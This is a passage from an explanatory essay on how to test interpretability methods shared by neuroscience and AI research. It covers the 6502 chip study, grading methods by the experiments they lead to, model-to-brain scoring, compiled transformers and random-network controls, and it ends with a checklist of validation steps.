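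Another method tested on the chip, Granger causality, checks whether one signal's past improves predictions of another signal's future. It correctly showed that the decoder influences the chip's status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator, which stores results. But it also linked two independent parts of the decoder when the chip ran Donkey Kong, and failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers when it ran Pitfall.

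### What the failure counts against

The chip has some of the properties that brains and artificial networks share:

| Property | The MOS 6502 |
|---|---|
| High-dimensional | Yes, with 3,510 transistors |
| Distributed | Partly; a number is a pattern across eight bits, but each operation has its own circuit |
| Nonlinear | Yes, since every transistor is a switch |
| Hierarchical | Yes in its construction, from transistors to gates to modules, though signals run in a repeated cycle |
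| Shaped by its task | By design only; a small team built it to run any program |

The study therefore shows that high dimensionality, nonlinearity and hierarchy are not enough to make these methods informative. It doesn't show that the methods can't be applied, since Jonas and Kording could run them all. It also isn't evidence about whether brains and artificial networks reach similar solutions, because nobody trained the chip on a task.

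Jonas and Kording's chip study counts only partly against the methods. Several results were true, and the errors came mostly from overinterpreting them. Jonas and Kording describe their test as a check on the "naïve use" of the methods, and each analysis stopped where a careful researcher would have started a follow-up experiment. They suggest that lesions would reveal more if the chip ran a program that repeated a single operation. They did not test decoders or similarity analysis, so the study is not evidence against either.

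Some of the failure probably comes from using a designed machine. Donkey Kong and Space Invaders are different programs, stored in memory, that run on the same transistors. A trained network has no separate program because what it has learned is in its weights, so searching it for units that serve one task is more promising. The chip is also fragile. More than half of the single lesions stopped at least one game, whereas researchers can often remove most of an artificial network's parameters with little loss of performance.

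Jonas and Kording reply that brains also contain specialised modules and rhythms that may act as clocks, and they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. Lindsay considers artificial networks a fairer test, because their units compute weighted sums in parallel, roughly as neurons do. This argument is good for decoders, whose weighted sums mean little in a chip, but weaker for tuning and lesions, which can also mislead in artificial networks and brains. Highly selective units turned out to be unimportant in many image classifiers, and silencing Nif in finches gave misleading results.

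### From a null result to a confirmed prediction

Lindsay proposes judging a method by the experiments it leads to. A researcher applies the method to an artificial network and gives the result one of four grades. From lowest to highest, these are for a result that is null or uninterpretable, one that offers some intuition but is too vague to act on, one that is clear enough to guide a new experiment, and one whose predictions are confirmed by that experiment.

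Her worked example is a network that classifies handwritten digits despite different kinds of noise in the images. The method is demixed PCA, which looks for components that each depend on only one variable, here either the digit or the noise. A small example shows how this differs from ordinary PCA:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, blurred | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 1, grainy | 4 | 3 | 1 |
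| 7, blurred | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| 7, grainy | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Ordinary PCA does not use the labels. Its first component gives the two units weights of 0.75 and 0.66, so it varies with both the digit and the noise. Demixed PCA first averages the responses over the kinds of noise to isolate the effect of the digit, and over the digits to isolate the effect of the noise. It then finds weighted sums of the units that can reconstruct each effect. Here, unit 2 alone gives the digit, and unit 1 minus unit 2 gives the noise.

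If the components remain mixed in a real network, Lindsay considers the analysis inconclusive. A clean separation suggests that the network keeps digit and noise information apart, but it is only an observation. To test this interpretation, the researcher rebuilds the activity without the noise components. If the network uses the other components to recognise digits, its accuracy should rise.

In the example, unit 1's responses become 3, 3, 7 and 7 after the noise is removed. Suppose the next stage classifies an image as the digit 7 whenever unit 1's response exceeds 3.5. It misclassified the grainy 1 as a 7 before the removal, but classifies all four images correctly afterwards. If the next stage instead used only unit 2, the removal would change nothing, even though the components were just as cleanly separated. A good version of the test would also remove random directions with the same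 variance, to check that the improvement is specific to the noise components.

Lindsay prefers to test new methods on networks whose workings nobody knows. Developers usually use data with a known answer, but a researcher who knows the answer may steer the analysis towards it without noticing. Simple test data also favour methods that find the simple mechanisms people already expect, while trained networks may use algorithms nobody has thought of. Finding an unexpected mechanism that further experiments confirm is stronger evidence that the method works than recovering a familiar one.

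The procedure still requires judgement about what counts as interpretable, so Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and report every outcome, including failures. She illustrates such a report with a table that grades demixed PCA, RSA and tuning on several networks. She describes no experiments behind the grades, so the table's "confirmed" for RSA is not evidence that RSA works.

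### Candidates that include the true model

Researchers who score models against brain recordings hope that the best-scoring model is the one most like the brain. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this in *System Identification of Neural Systems* by replacing the brain with an artificial network. They compared this network with six candidate designs, including its own. The candidate that shared its design had usually been trained from different random starting weights. The conditions were better than in any experiment on animals, with no noise and 3,000 recorded units per layer.

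Linear regression gave the right design the highest score for most layers, but it scored a wrong design highest for several layers of three networks. Some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrence, matched the recurrent network CORnet-S best. A neuroscientist with the same scores would have wrongly concluded that the system contained feedback loops. CKA scored the right design highest every time, though sometimes by a small margin. The margin grew when the researchers included all of the target's units.

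The choice of images mattered too. Han and colleagues measured how clearly a score singled out the right design with the index

(score of the right design − average of the others) / (score of the right design + average of the others)

Scores of 0.8 and 0.6, for instance, give a value of 0.14. Photographs and pictures of objects gave higher values than textures and noise, even for early layers, although benchmarks of early visual areas have used textures and noise. The comparison is somewhat uneven because there were only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 of every other kind.

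In a harder test, Han and colleagues left the target's exact design out of the candidates and used the scores only to determine whether the target used convolution or attention. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly for 15 target layers under CKA and 10 under regression. Neuroscientists usually face this harder problem, because no candidate is an exact copy of the brain. Regression also predicted monkey visual areas from AlexNet about as well as it predicted one AlexNet from another, so a higher score may no longer be strong evidence that a design is right.

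### Transformers with a planted algorithm

Han and colleagues knew the design of each target but not the algorithm it had learned. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, made transformers whose algorithms are also known. Their compiler translates a short program into a transformer's weights, much as an ordinary compiler translates code into instructions for a computer. One program reports, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The model marks each x, then uses attention to average the marks.

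This model's running vector has 14 dimensions, each with a known meaning. Lindner and colleagues compressed it to eight dimensions, once with a method trained to preserve the model's computation and once with PCA. The trained method kept the marks and the running fraction and dropped the irrelevant letters. PCA did not separate the necessary features from the unnecessary ones in this way, so variance was again a poor guide to importance.

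Compiled models keep their variables unusually separate, because the compiler gives each one its own perpendicular directions. A method that relies on this separation could pass the test and then fail on a trained network. Compression makes the models more realistic, but it can also change the algorithm they run. When Lindner and colleagues compressed a model compiled from a number-sorting program, it remained almost perfectly accurate, but it seemed to store each number's target position as a single value instead of using a separate dimension for every position. The original program then no longer exactly described the algorithm that a method should find.

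They therefore treat success on compiled models as a "minimum bar". *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) likewise warns that results on such models may not carry over to naturally trained ones. Sun and Toneva avoided part of this problem by training networks to follow known algorithms, though on a very simple task. A larger collection of compiled models would still make it harder to tune a method to a few examples. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, provide 121 programs with their compiled transformers. They had hoped a language model could write the programs, but GPT-4-turbo got only 57 of 101 right.

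### Untrained networks and a dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that apparently responded to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 voxels contain only noise and each has a 0.1% chance of passing the threshold, about ten will pass.

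*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It cites reports of plausible results from networks with random weights for many methods, including probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits, which are small sets of components that together perform a task. It proposes comparing a trained network with many randomised copies analysed in the same way. If k of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, then

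p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, three of which do as well, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

In one experiment, researchers trained linear probes to predict from the activations of the language model BERT whether a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer's probe accuracy differed significantly from the accuracy on 100 randomised versions of the model. A randomised model still gives each word its own vector, and the average vector for a review still reflects its words, so a probe can learn the directions for "awful" and "superb".

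The probe therefore correctly shows what can be decoded, but it would be a mistake to attribute that result to BERT's training. The experiment doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, since its later layers outperformed the random ones by a growing margin. When the probes decoded parts of speech instead, only the middle layers significantly outperformed the random networks.

A third experiment kept a language model's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the latitude and longitude of places. This fell to about 38% at the last random layer. The trained layers did significantly better than the random ones by the last layer, so they had learned something about geography, but much of what the probe could read was already in the word vectors.

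The right control depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered, and randomising all except the word vectors tests what the later layers add. Rotating a layer's activity doesn't change a linear probe's accuracy, so it is useless as a control for probing. It is a good control for claims about single units, though, because the columns of the randomly rotated data no longer correspond to the original units. If those columns look just as selective, the selectivity is not special to the original units.

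An explanation that beats a random network may still not be the only one that fits. Suppose a model copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units A and B, and responds if either is on. A circuit with only A reproduces the model's output, and so does a circuit with only B. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 distinguishes the two circuits, because the full model responds but the circuit with only B predicts no response. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this the deeper problem, because in a large network nobody knows in advance which intervention will distinguish the rival explanations.

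### What each test can show

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up experiments on a trained network with unknown workings | Whether a method leads to correct predictions, including unexpected ones | Mechanisms that the method overlooked |
| A system with a known answer | Both false findings and missed ones | Whether the method does as well on less tidy systems |
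| A random network | Findings that do not depend on training | A method's failure to find real mechanisms |

A method that always reported "nothing found" would pass every test on random networks, so researchers also need the other two kinds of test. A positive result is weak evidence if the method would often give one even when there was nothing to find, as is also true of a model's score against brain recordings.

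For someone who borrows a method from the other field, the tests suggest these checks:

1. Write down the claim before the analysis, and record how many units, layers, components and settings you try. Correct for that number, or confirm the result on new data.
2. Try the method on a system with a known answer that resembles yours where it matters, for example in its noise, redundancy and share of recorded units.
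3. Repeat the analysis on a control that lacks the property you claim but keeps the rest, and report how far the real system exceeds it.
4. Vary the stimuli, the sample of units and, where possible, the trained network. A result that depends on one set of images may be about the images.
5. Find an intervention for which your explanation and its best rival predict different outcomes, and compare it with a control intervention of the same size.

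These checks usually take little computation in an artificial network. Shuffling labels or rotating one layer's activity requires no retraining, and 20 random controls are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. Neuroscientists can't randomise an animal's synapses and record again, but they can shuffle labels, add a known signal to simulated recordings with realistic noise, and test the resulting prediction in the animal.
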